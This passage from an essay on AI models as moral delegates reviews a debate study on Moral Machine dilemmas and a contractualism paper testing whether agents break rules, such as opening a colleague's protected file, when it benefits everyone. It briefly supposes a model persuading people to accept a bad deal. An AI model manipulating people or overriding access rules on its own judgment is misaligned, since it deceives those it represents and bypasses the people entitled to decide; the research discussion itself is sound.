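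They ran each debate only once and note that newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so these percentages may not hold today, but the design problem would remain. If a stubborn model played Kira's pork delegates and a compliant one played the delegates who want the pie, the result would depend on the choice of models as well as her credences. A designer could run the debate again with the roles swapped and distrust any result that changed.

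In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues asked whether debate brings models closer to human views. Five models from different companies voted privately on 1,000 dilemmas of the kind used in the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. When they disagreed, they saw one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. They reached unanimity in 94.7% of cases.

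The researchers estimated how much each of nine features, such as the number of people in danger or whether they were crossing legally, affected a group's chance of being spared. They then averaged the differences between the models' results and those of the survey respondents, so a score of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Whose choices | Distance from human preferences before debate | After debate |
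|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.111 | 0.320 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.277 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.310 | 0.315 |
| DeepSeek | 0.313 | 0.305 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.373 | 0.308 |
| The whole group | 0.209 (all private votes pooled) | 0.315 (collective decisions) |

Todorov and colleagues attribute the change to the models coming to rely on simple rules during debate. For example, people usually spare humans over animals, but after debate the models almost always did. The models' preference for saving the larger group also became stronger than people's. A model that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote. Qwen3, which had been closest to human preferences, changed its vote most often.

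The table also suggests a less dramatic explanation, that unanimity removed the benefit of pooling the models' votes. Four of the five models were individually almost as close to human preferences after the debate as before it, or slightly closer. The pooled votes had matched people better than most of the models did because the models' errors partly canceled out. Drawing one of the five private votes at random for each dilemma would have roughly preserved that benefit, which is a reason to use a real lottery when the delegates are models.

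Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that debate made the decisions morally worse. The human figures come from people who answered alone, and they might also have moved toward simple rules after a discussion.

### Simulating the whole bargain in one model

A designer can ask one model to work out what the parties would agree to, instead of giving each party its own delegate. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* for AI systems whose decisions affect people with conflicting values. They start from contractualism, the moral view that such people should do what they would agree to under fair conditions. Working out that agreement in full takes too many resources for everyday decisions, so they suggest that an AI choose among shortcuts. It could apply an existing rule, use fixed weights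 for each person's welfare, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation among the people affected.

In their formula for this choice, the AI picks the method with the highest expected Nash product (all the parties' gains multiplied together) minus the cost of using the method. The formula is meant to show when thinking harder is worthwhile, but subtracting a cost brings back the problem of putting people's preferences on a common scale. Suppose following a rule gives two people a gain of 1 each at no cost, and simulating a bargain would find a deal worth 2 to each at a cost of 4. The rule scores 1 and the bargain 0, so the AI follows the rule. Doubling one person's numbers doesn't change her preferences, but the rule then scores 2 and the bargain 4, so the AI simulates the bargain.

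Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible version but didn't use it in their experiment. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In half, following the usual rule was the right answer. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. They gave several models one of four instructions.

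| Instruction | Accuracy on cases where the rule was right | Accuracy on cases where breaking it was right | Length of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just give an answer | nearly perfect | reasonable, but lower | shortest |
| Find the relevant rules and apply them | nearly perfect | low | short |
| Simulate a negotiation among those affected | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | longest |
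| Choose between rules and negotiation, depending on the stakes and how unusual the case is | nearly perfect | high | in between |

This shows that models can follow the reasoning and save effort when a case is simple. It doesn't show that they can predict consent, because the researchers chose the correct answers themselves, and these always matched the result of a good simulated bargain. The cases included no colleague who would have gained from having the file opened but would still have objected. Real people do object to this, because they value being asked.

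### Would people accept the deal?

None of these experiments asked people whether they would accept a deal their delegate had made. The experiments relied on predicted approval, the researchers' own labels, or averages from people who had answered a survey on their own.

The cooperative could run a direct test by having its 100 members and their representatives bargain separately over a month of dinners. Each member would then say whether she would accept each menu, without knowing which was which. Average approval wouldn't be enough, because a menu could please 95 members and break a religious rule that matters to the other five. The members would also have to answer before reading the representatives' arguments, because otherwise a model that could talk someone into accepting a bad deal would look like a good representative.

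Levine and colleagues suggest a simpler check, in which AI debaters bargain on behalf of different groups and a human committee accepts or rejects the result. The committee could catch obvious mistakes, such as a delegate for the valley's residents trading their homes for a better bus timetable. But its members would still be guessing what the residents would accept, when they could ask the residents directly.
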